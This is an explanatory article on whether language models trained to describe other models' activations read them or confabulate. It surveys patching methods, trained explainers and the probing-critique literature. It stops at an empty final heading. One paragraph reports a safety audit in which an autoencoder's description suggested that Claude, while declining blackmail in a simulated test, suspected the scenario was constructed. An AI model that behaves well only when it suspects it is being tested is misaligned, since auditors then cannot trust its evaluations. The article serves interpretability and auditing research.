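# Whether models trained to describe other models' activations are reading or confabulating

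## How can one language model describe another's activations?

An activation explainer is a language model that takes in the activations of another language model, called the target model, and produces text about them. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns input text into output text, and to a person they look like long lists of decimals. Since 2024, several groups have built explainers that describe activations in plain English or answer questions about them. A language model can write a fluent, plausible sentence about a list of numbers even if the numbers had no influence on it, so fluency is not evidence that an explainer has read the activations.

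### From words to vectors, and from one model into another

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs into the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at one word can take up content from earlier words. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately. Neither module overwrites what it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field, each module adds its output to a running total:

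vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position.

Suppose the target model reads "Writing in Norwegian, the novelist Ingrid Halvorsen thanked her editor," and that Halvorsen comes from Norway. After the first layer, the activation at the end of "Halvorsen" holds little more than a piece of a surname. By the middle layers, attention may have brought in "Ingrid", "novelist" and "Norwegian", and the MLPs may have added facts that the target learned in training, such as the writer's country. The activation holds nothing about the editor, because attention in these models cannot draw on later tokens. A middle-layer activation therefore mixes information from the text with information from the model's weights, and nothing in it marks which source each piece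 came from.

The simplest way to put such a vector into words is the logit lens, which multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. This ranks single tokens, so "Norway" might appear near the top, but the method can't produce a sentence about Norway. Explainers get sentences by passing the vector to a second language model.

Because the second model also keeps one vector per token, a researcher can replace one of its vectors with an activation from the target. The researcher puts a dummy token, such as a question mark, in the second model's prompt and replaces that token's vector at a chosen layer. The remaining layers then process the activation as if it belonged to a word in the prompt. The prompt contains none of the original sentence's words, so anything the second model gets from that sentence must come through the vector. The second model is usually a copy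 of the target, so the vector has the right length and the two models encode information in similar ways.

### Patching without training

The first explainers of this kind needed no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step procedure: run the target model on a text and save an activation, transform the activation if the two models differ, run the second model on an inspection prompt up to a chosen layer, then patch in the activation and continue the run. The inspection prompt serves as a question. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the activation patched in at the question mark. The repetition leads the model to name what the vector represents. Another prompt lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, so the model continues by describing the patched vector.

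They used the second prompt on "Diana, Princess of Wales", taking the last token's activation from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 gave a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates and her humanitarian work. The input text was the same throughout, so the changes must come from the choice of layer. This is decent evidence that the descriptions depend on the activation, but much weaker evidence that the activation at layer 6 contains Diana's dates. Once the vector identifies Diana, the layers above the patch can supply her biography from the second model's own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information, and that their method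 shows only what the model can decode with the help of that computation.

Working at the same time, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put the activation into a request to repeat or summarize a message. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat, repeated the placeholder five times, swapped in the activation at layer 3 and had the model continue from "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They also noticed that the model tended to run on. If an activation yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may contain the whole claim, or only the mountain, with the tourists following from ordinary habits of English prose. To tell these apart they gave each word a relevancy score:

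score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | prompt, earlier words, no activation inserted)

A high score means that the activation made the word more likely than the preceding words alone would have. This is an early attempt to measure, word by word, how much an explanation depends on the activation. A low score can mean that the activation lacks the content or that the earlier words already made the word likely. For example, if the explainer has written "Halvorsen, a novelist from" and would have continued with "Norway" anyway, "Norway" gets a low score even if the activation encodes it.

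Untrained patching can do better than chance. On questions about the state of objects in a text game, SelfIE recovered 60% to 80% of the states, about as well as a linear probe (a small classifier trained on activations) with 100 training examples. Random guessing would have recovered about half, because the prompt offered only two states to choose from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues beat a trained probe on six of twelve fact-extraction tasks, scoring 48% against the probe's 5% on naming a company's chief executive. Their scoring was generous, though, because they patched each activation into every layer of the second model in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer.

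### Training an explainer on questions and answers

An ordinary language model has never been trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation takes the place of a word's vector. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first circulated in December 2024) attributes the brittleness of the untrained methods to this mismatch and proposes training the second model on the task. The paper uses "LatentQA" to mean the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and calls its training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

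Each of Pan and colleagues' training examples begins with a control, an instruction that gives the target a distinctive behaviour, and a stimulus, an ordinary request. If the control is "Imagine you are a pirate" and the stimulus is "What color is the sky?", the target replies like a pirate. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, the dialogues and the question-answer pairs, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The explainer, which begins as a copy of the target, receives the activations and the question, and training raises the probability it gives to the written answer. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserted them at the explainer's layer 0, so that it had as many layers as possible to process them. Across the dataset's 16,732 examples, the control supplies a goal in 4,670, a persona in 3,359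 and a piece of information in 8,703.

Early versions of the explainer often failed to generalize. Activations from a control such as "Imagine you are a pirate" encode those words, so an explainer can learn to copy "pirate" from them without learning anything about how the target will behave. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld the control's activations in part of the training data and supplied only those from the stimulus. A stimulus such as "What color is the sky?" doesn't mention pirates, but its activations contain traces of the control because attention carries information forward from earlier text.

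Training made a large difference. When the target had a hidden instruction to play a famous person, the trained explainer identified the persona more often than SelfIE did, by 76 percentage points on an easy list and 77 on a hard one. But the answer key, like those for later explainers, comes from a model that read the instruction, and nobody can check it against what the activation encodes. If the target ignores an instruction to act like a pirate, the key still contains "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues knew this, so they worked on making the target follow its instructions more faithfully.

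### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one explainer that could take activations from many sources and answer questions far from its training data. Their prompts give a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question. To ask about three activations from layer 18, one would write "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activation to the vector already at each placeholder:

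h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector, v is the target's activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from any layer arrive at a comparable size. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its original length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h outright, as in LIT, but at this layer the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

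The oracles trained on about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target:

| Training task | Examples | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the tokens before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer yes/no questions on sentiment, truth, tense and the like | 336,000 | Labels on the text, from seven existing datasets |
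| Answer questions about the system prompt (the LatentQA data) | 64,000 | A model that read the system prompt |

Every answer in this training mixture is a fact about text. Half of the first task, some 300,000 examples, trains the oracle to recover input words that came before the activation. That skill could carry over to content that the target added, but training never rewarded the oracle for reporting what the target computed rather than what the text contained. Karvonen and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving most of the classification examples a single activation, because the oracle could use a whole sequence of activations to recover the text and classify that instead.

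For the open models, the oracle consists of the target's own weights plus a small set of trainable ones. The version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 differs in that all the weights were trainable, the activation replaced the placeholder's vector, and the context task covered only earlier tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles mainly on models that had been given secrets through further training. They also report that the oracles often guess wrong and, because they were never trained to express doubt, tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

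*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't use questions. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer, which writes a free-form description of an activation, with a reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the original activation.

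Developers already use these tools to examine models before release. In the February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed activation oracles among the methods it had tried in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used NLAs to audit that model and Claude Mythos Preview. In one simulated test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's description of its activations included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the activations carried that suspicion, the good behaviour is weak evidence of how Claude would act outside a test, but if the verbalizer made the line up, the auditors have learned nothing about Claude from it.

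### Four routes to a correct answer

In the earlier novelist example, an explainer receives the activation at "Halvorsen" and the question "Which Scandinavian country does this person come from?" Its answer, "Norway", is correct, but at least four different processes could have produced it.

The explainer may have read the target's state. In that case, as the target processed the name, its layers wrote a representation of Norway as Halvorsen's country into the residual stream, and the explainer's answer depends on that representation. Only this route provides what Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call privileged information in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, meaning information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

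The explainer may have recovered the input text, a step Li and colleagues call inversion. The activation retains traces of "Writing in Norwegian", and the explainer infers from them what anyone reading the sentence would infer. The answer then comes from the activation, but it describes a sentence the investigator already had.

The explainer may have read only the name from the activation and supplied the country from facts about Halvorsen in its own weights. It would then output "Norway" even if the target had no information about her. When the explainer is a copy of the target, this is hard to detect from accuracy, because both models learned the same facts and will usually give the same answers.

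The explainer may instead have guessed from the wording of the question. The word "Scandinavian" leaves three possible countries, so an explainer that ignores the activation can be right a third of the time, or half the time on a yes/no question.

The routes can also combine. Anthropic's post introducing activation oracles describes a target whose activations contain several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle trained to predict user demographics might get the clues from the target's activations and make the inference itself.

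Two changes to the experiment would help separate the routes. One is to give the explainer an activation from an unrelated sentence. The other is to keep the sentence about Halvorsen but retrain the target to associate her with Denmark.

| How "Norway" arose | Unrelated activation | Same sentence, target now associates her with Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the target's state | Answer should change | Answer should change |
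| Recovered from the text | Answer should change | Answer stays "Norway" |
| Explainer's own knowledge of the name | Answer should change | Answer stays "Norway" |
| Guess from the question | Answer stays "Norway" | Answer stays "Norway" |

### A true claim and a grounded claim

Most evaluations compare an explainer's answer with an answer key, which shows whether the answer is true but not whether it depends on the activation. A claim that depends on the activation is a grounded claim. A confabulation is a fluent claim that the activation does not support, so a lucky guess of "Norway" is a confabulation even though it earns full marks.

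The opposite case matters at least as much to an auditor. Suppose the target wrongly associates Halvorsen with Denmark, and the explainer detects this and answers "Denmark". This answer doesn't match the key, but it accurately describes the target and reveals an error that the sentence alone could not have revealed.

Showing that an answer is grounded, meaning that it changes when the activation changes, rules out a pure guess but doesn't show which part of the activation made the difference. An answer that the explainer recovered from the text also depends on the activation, and so does one that needed the activation only for Halvorsen's name.

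A claim in a description can be about the input, the world, or the target model's state. "The text mentions Norwegian" is about the input, and anyone can check it by reading the text. "Halvorsen comes from Norway" is about the world, and could be checked in a reference book. "The model takes Halvorsen to be Norwegian" is about the target's state. Auditors mostly want claims of this last kind, which usually can't be checked against a known answer.

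## What did the critiques of probing show about trained decoders?

Before anyone trained language models to describe activations, researchers used probes for a simpler version of the job: picking one label for an activation from a fixed list, such as "noun" or "verb". In a review of the method, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the model under study as f, its activations at layer ℓ as f_ℓ(x), and the probe as a second function g that maps those activations to a property z:

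g: f_ℓ(x) → z

Researchers freeze the model f, train a probe g on labelled examples and report the probe's accuracy on new ones. An activation oracle fits the same description, except that g is a language model and its output z can be any text.

Early papers often took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model f had learned the property. But the score also depends on the probe g and the examples used to train it, as Belinkov points out. A series of papers between 2018 and 2021 worked out how much these affect the score, and many of the tests that researchers now run on explainers derive from those papers.

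### Untrained networks score almost as well

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared how much grammar a network learns from different training tasks. They used LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. As a baseline, they included an untrained LSTM with random weights, which had learned no grammar.

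They trained probes on two tasks. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word one of 45 tags. Supertagging assigns each word one of 1,327 tags, which describe how it combines with the words around it. The figures below show the percentage of words tagged correctly by probes on the best layer of each network, and by a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

| | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of probe data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of probe data |
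|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent tag for the word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best model on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it did worse than the simple rule.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random, untrained LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each vector without destroying them, so that a probe with enough examples can recover the words and memorize which tags go with which combinations. They tested this by training probes to identify a word's neighbours, and the probes did better on the untrained network's activations than on those of any trained network. So the probe had learned the grammar itself, from text that the untrained network had preserved. An explainer does much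 the same if it recovers the input text from activations and answers from that text. The experiment also suggests that the trained networks had encoded some grammar, since neighbouring words were harder to recover from their activations but probes still predicted tags better.

### Random labels and selectivity

A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured directly how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, and built a control task as follows:

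1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a part-of-speech tag for each word at random, with common tags drawn more often.
3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence. If "the" draws "verb", it is a verb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and test it on new sentences.

ELMo can't have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. The probe has to identify the word from its activation and recall the arbitrary tag, so it can do no better than chance on words it never met in training. The measure they proposed is

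selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and their part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all the extra capacity went to memorization. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

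Low selectivity weakens the case for crediting the activations, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy came from the probe itself. The control task shows what the probe *could* memorize, and the probe may have relied on something different when it learned the real tags. A selectivity of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 4.5 points and the probe the other 92.8.

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, so judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to add almost nothing. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does well there has to use something other than word identity.

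Hewitt and Liang also looked at the probes' mistakes. The larger probe often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspected that it had detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself. An explainer that finds traces of "Halvorsen" and "Norwegian" in an activation and joins them into a sentence would be doing the same on a larger scale.

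### Measuring the decoder's effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, she can send very little. But Bob also needs the probe that makes the predictions, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

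One way to include this cost is an online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob both train a probe on them, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The length of the message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap to send.

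Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Encoding the 950,000 training labels without any learning would take over 5 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Message length, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words, no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

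At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the message for the random tags was almost twice as long. Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Message length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. On a task of labelling phrases, a trained ELMo scored 86.4%, compared with 77.6% for one with random upper layers, and its message was about half as long.

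### Why activations can't hold more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the premise of the whole exercise. They treated probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

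where H is uncertainty in bits. If a person is equally likely to come from Norway or Denmark, H(T) is 1 bit. If the activations settle the matter, H(T | R) is 0, and they carry 1 bit of information about the country.

Call the input text S. Pimentel and colleagues worked with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but their argument applies to any model with fixed weights:

1. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule, so R = f(S).
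2. Processing something can't add information to it (the data-processing inequality), so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)).
3. If no two texts produce the same activations, f has an inverse that recovers the text. Recovering the text is also processing, so I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; S).
4. Both inequalities can hold only if I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The first two steps show that activations carry no more information about any property than the text does. The third step shows that they carry no less, but it assumes that no two texts produce the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are vastly more possible vectors than texts, and they set aside computer rounding. The proof also uses the activations at every position, whereas many explainers receive the activation at only one position.

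The result applies even to claims about the model itself. Once the weights are fixed, the sentence about Ingrid Halvorsen determines whether the target will associate her with Norway, although someone reading the sentence can't tell. Information in this sense includes anything a decoder could extract with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of how T depends on S. By that standard, the number 8,633 contains the information that its prime factors are 89 and 97, though few people could work them out at a glance.

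That leaves two useful meanings for the privileged information that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked explainers to provide. The first is information that the model has made easier to use, as if it had already factored the number. Pimentel and colleagues showed that ease matters in practice when they compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's activations can't hold less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors. Yet in six languages the estimates were lower for BERT, by 4.2% in Turkish, because a probe trained on limited data couldn't extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction but didn't define it themselves. Voita and Titov's message length is one possible definition.

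The second is information about *which model* produced the activation. If the model M can vary, then for a given text the activations can differ only because the model differs. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(T; R | S) ≤ I(T; M | S)

With one fixed model, the right-hand side is zero. Suppose instead that half the activations come from the original target and half from a copy retrained to associate Halvorsen with Denmark. However well an investigator reads the sentence, they still have 1 bit of uncertainty about which country the model that produced a given activation associates with her. The activation can supply that bit.

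An auditor may also have only part of the text. If the system prompt is hidden, activations at later tokens can reveal its contents, as in the pirate example from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. That is useful to the auditor, but someone who had seen the prompt would learn nothing new from it.

### The dispute over simple probes

Many researchers took Hewitt and Liang's results as a reason to prefer simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their definition. A probe q can only underestimate the information in the activations:

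I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H_q is the probe's average prediction error in bits. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the true value, so they recommend using the best available probe, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the answer. They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, and ask why a measure should penalize memorization when people learn words by memorizing them.

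Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which compare the information in an activation with what remains after removing its context. Zhu and Rudzicz replied in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent ways to choose a probe, so the two proposals differed less than they appeared to. *Pareto Probing* (2020), by Pimentel and a different group of colleagues, took a middle position. It argued that researchers can game accuracy alone or simplicity alone, and should report how accuracy rises with complexity.

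Much of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions. One is whether an activation contains any trace of a property, which is best tested with the strongest decoder available. The other is whether the model has put the property into a form that its later layers could readily use. A strong decoder is a poor test of this because it may do the remaining computation itself. Even a linear probe can mislead, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe memorized 71.2% of the random tags. Explainers are powerful decoders, so a correct answer from one is good evidence that something in the activation was relevant, but much weaker evidence that the target model had reached the same answer.

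### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Even an ideal probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present. On one type of LSTM, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

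Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, both scores fell to between 63% and 64%, still above chance and still nearly equal. They also trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although that letter was irrelevant to the task. An explainer could therefore make a true, grounded claim about something that has no effect on the target's behaviour.

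One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property from its activations and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, used a projection to remove the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Because any damage to an activation might hurt the predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

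| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before removal (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower the model's performance. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than 5.

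The random comparison matters because the method removes so many dimensions. For fine-grained parts of speech, it removed 585 of BERT's 768, and removing that many at random lowered word-prediction accuracy by almost 38 points. For grammatical dependencies, it removed 738, which left accuracy at 7%, compared with 12% when the same number were removed at random. Both accuracies are so low that the comparison shows almost nothing about dependencies.

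Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, but with only six properties they could hardly have detected one. The phrase result is limited too, because the method erases only what linear classifiers can find and, as they suggest, BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Erasing phrase starts also lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points when it had to predict words hidden from it. Still, one clear case is enough to support their main claim, and phrase starts at the last layer, with the words visible, provide it.

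### Control tasks in 2026

These controls still overturn results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. It tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving an antonym. In 10 of the 72 model-task combinations, steering produced correct answers even though the logit lens couldn't find those answers in the unsteered model's activations at any layer. To check whether the activations contained the answers in a less direct form, Nadaf trained two-layer probes and compared them with control tasks.

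On one task, naming an object's typical colour, the probes seemed to succeed in six cases, with the right colour among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. The control task showed that they were relying on how often each colour appeared as an answer. If most answers come from a short list of common colours, ten guesses will usually include the right one whatever the activation holds. Nadaf rejected all six results, which without the control would have passed as evidence that the models' activations held the colours.

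Other results hold up against these critiques. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and patched them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained linear probes to predict which activations would lead to a correct answer. A probe might do this just by learning where in the reasoning an activation came from, so they built control labels separately for each token position. They report that the probes succeeded in all 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and in 24 of the 25 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

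A control can also change which layers seem to encode a property best. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 features of words, such as how concrete or emotional they are, and subtracted the score on shuffled labels from the raw score to get selectivity. In BERT-like models, about 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by raw score, but only 7% were by selectivity.

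### When the probe is a language model

Nearly all of these probes started from random weights, so their answers could come only from the activations or from patterns in their training labels. An explainer's answers can also come from what it learned about language and the world during pretraining.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), an early example of the difficulty, used a pretrained language model as the probe. The probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which uses random labels, and 19.80 points higher on the real task. By the usual interpretation, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations contribute nothing when the labels are random. If the control score were due entirely to the probe, the probe should be able to learn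 the random labels from any activations. But it has to identify each word first, and it does that using the activations.

An explainer's world knowledge can also improve its results on the old measures, making the activations seem to contain information that the explainer supplied. Suppose researchers train an explainer to name people's home countries and then train another copy on randomly assigned countries. The first can recognize a name in the activation and supply a country it learned in pretraining, while the second has to memorize each pairing. Selectivity would be high even if the target had never linked any of these people with a country. Voita and Titov's message would also be short, because the explainer would need few examples to learn the real task.

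Answers in free text add a practical difficulty. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Explainers are supposed to report goals, personas and beliefs, for which a random but equally plausible answer is harder to define. Most of the critiques nonetheless carry over to explainers in some form:

| Finding about probes | Test for an explainer |
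|---|---|
| Probes do well on untrained networks (Zhang and Bowman) | Train the same explainer on activations from a target with random weights |
| Probes can learn arbitrary labels (Hewitt and Liang) | Train the explainer on randomly reassigned answers |
| Similar accuracy can hide different effort (Voita and Titov) | Compare how quickly the explainer learns from real and random answers |
| A fixed model's activations add no information to its text (Pimentel and colleagues) | Give a model the text without the activations; keep the text and change the target |
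| A model may not use what a probe finds (Ravichander and colleagues; Elazar and colleagues) | Remove or alter the described property in the target and see whether its behaviour changes |

The tests in the fourth row deal most directly with world knowledge. If a model with the same pretraining as the explainer answers just as well from the text, the activations have not improved the explainer's score. Changing the target, as in the Denmark example, is a stronger test because it can make world knowledge give the wrong answer.

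## Can an explainer answer from the input text or from its own knowledge?

The simplest way to find out whether an explainer needs activations is to ask it the same questions without them. Li and colleagues ran this check on Patchscopes and on LIT, the training method of Pan and colleagues, using fact-extraction tasks from the original evaluations of both methods. They then built a test in which neither the input text nor general knowledge should be enough to answer the questions.

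### The same questions without the activations

Each example pairs a snippet of text with a question about something in it. One snippet ends "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the task is to name the official currency. The explainer receives the question and the target's activations on the snippet. The text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model, receives the question and the snippet itself. Li and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, with the same model as target and explainer. They averaged over activations from layers 1 to 15 and counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared in its first 20 tokens.

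| Task | Examples | LIT, Llama (%) | Text only, Llama (%) | LIT, Ministral (%) | Text only, Ministral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 79 | 82 | 77 | 85 |
| Food's country of origin | 36 | 45 | 58 | 48 | 45 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 66 | 59 | 59 | 57 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 84 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| Product's maker | 864 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 41 | 43 | 39 | 67 |
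| Average | | 64 | 64 | 61 | 68 |

Patchscopes did worse, averaging 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral. Its results were also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the Llama average rose to 49%.

On Llama, LIT beat the baseline by 7 and 8 points on the two athlete tasks, and both differences were statistically significant. The scoring rule may explain them, because LIT was trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often uses its first 20 tokens on preamble.

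These scores don't rule out that LIT read the target's state. The target may well have retrieved "New Zealand dollar" while processing the snippet, and LIT may have taken the answer from there. But a model with no access to the target scores the same, so a score of 64% is no evidence that LIT did. The tasks can test whether an activation has lost information about the text, but not whether the target has added any.

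Li and colleagues also found that the question could override the activations. When they tentatively suggested the forint in the question about the New Zealand coin, LIT answered with the New Zealand dollar instead. When they insisted that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered with the shekel, although the activations were the same. Harmless rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points.

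### Rebuilding the text first

An explainer that never sees the text could still answer from it by recovering it from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two texts produce the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformer language models. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two texts with the same activations, and they give an algorithm that recovers the exact input from hidden activations. The text can therefore always be recovered in principle.

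Li and colleagues tested whether it works well enough in practice to account for the benchmark scores:

1. They trained an inverter, another copy of Llama, to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from web search results.
2. They gave the inverter activations from the fact-extraction snippets, which it had not trained on.
3. They passed the rebuilt snippet and the question to an ordinary Llama, with no activations.

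When the inverter had the activations at every position, as LIT does, it rebuilt the snippets almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. Llama averaged 64% accuracy when it answered from the rebuilt text, which matched both LIT's accuracy and Llama's own accuracy on the original text.

A single activation, which is what Patchscopes uses, preserved much less. The better of two inverters had a BLEU score of only 13. Its rebuilt snippets kept the kind of event but lost the details, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and the siblings Percy and Eric Snow into Michael and Joe Swan. Even so, answers based on these snippets were correct about 30% of the time. Patchscopes was correct about 10% of the time from the same layer with one attempt per question, and 38% with the many attempts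 it usually makes.

The rebuilt text could conceivably carry some of the target's own knowledge, for instance if the inverter filled gaps with what the target associated with a name. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the text exactly. The larger gap in the argument is that their experiment doesn't show whether LIT rebuilds the text, only that the activations make it possible. The inverter learned to do so from millions of passages, whereas LIT trained on fewer than 17,000 examples and was not instructed to reproduce the text. There is more reason to suspect activation oracles of rebuilding it, because their training included recovering earlier words.

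### Questions that the text may not settle

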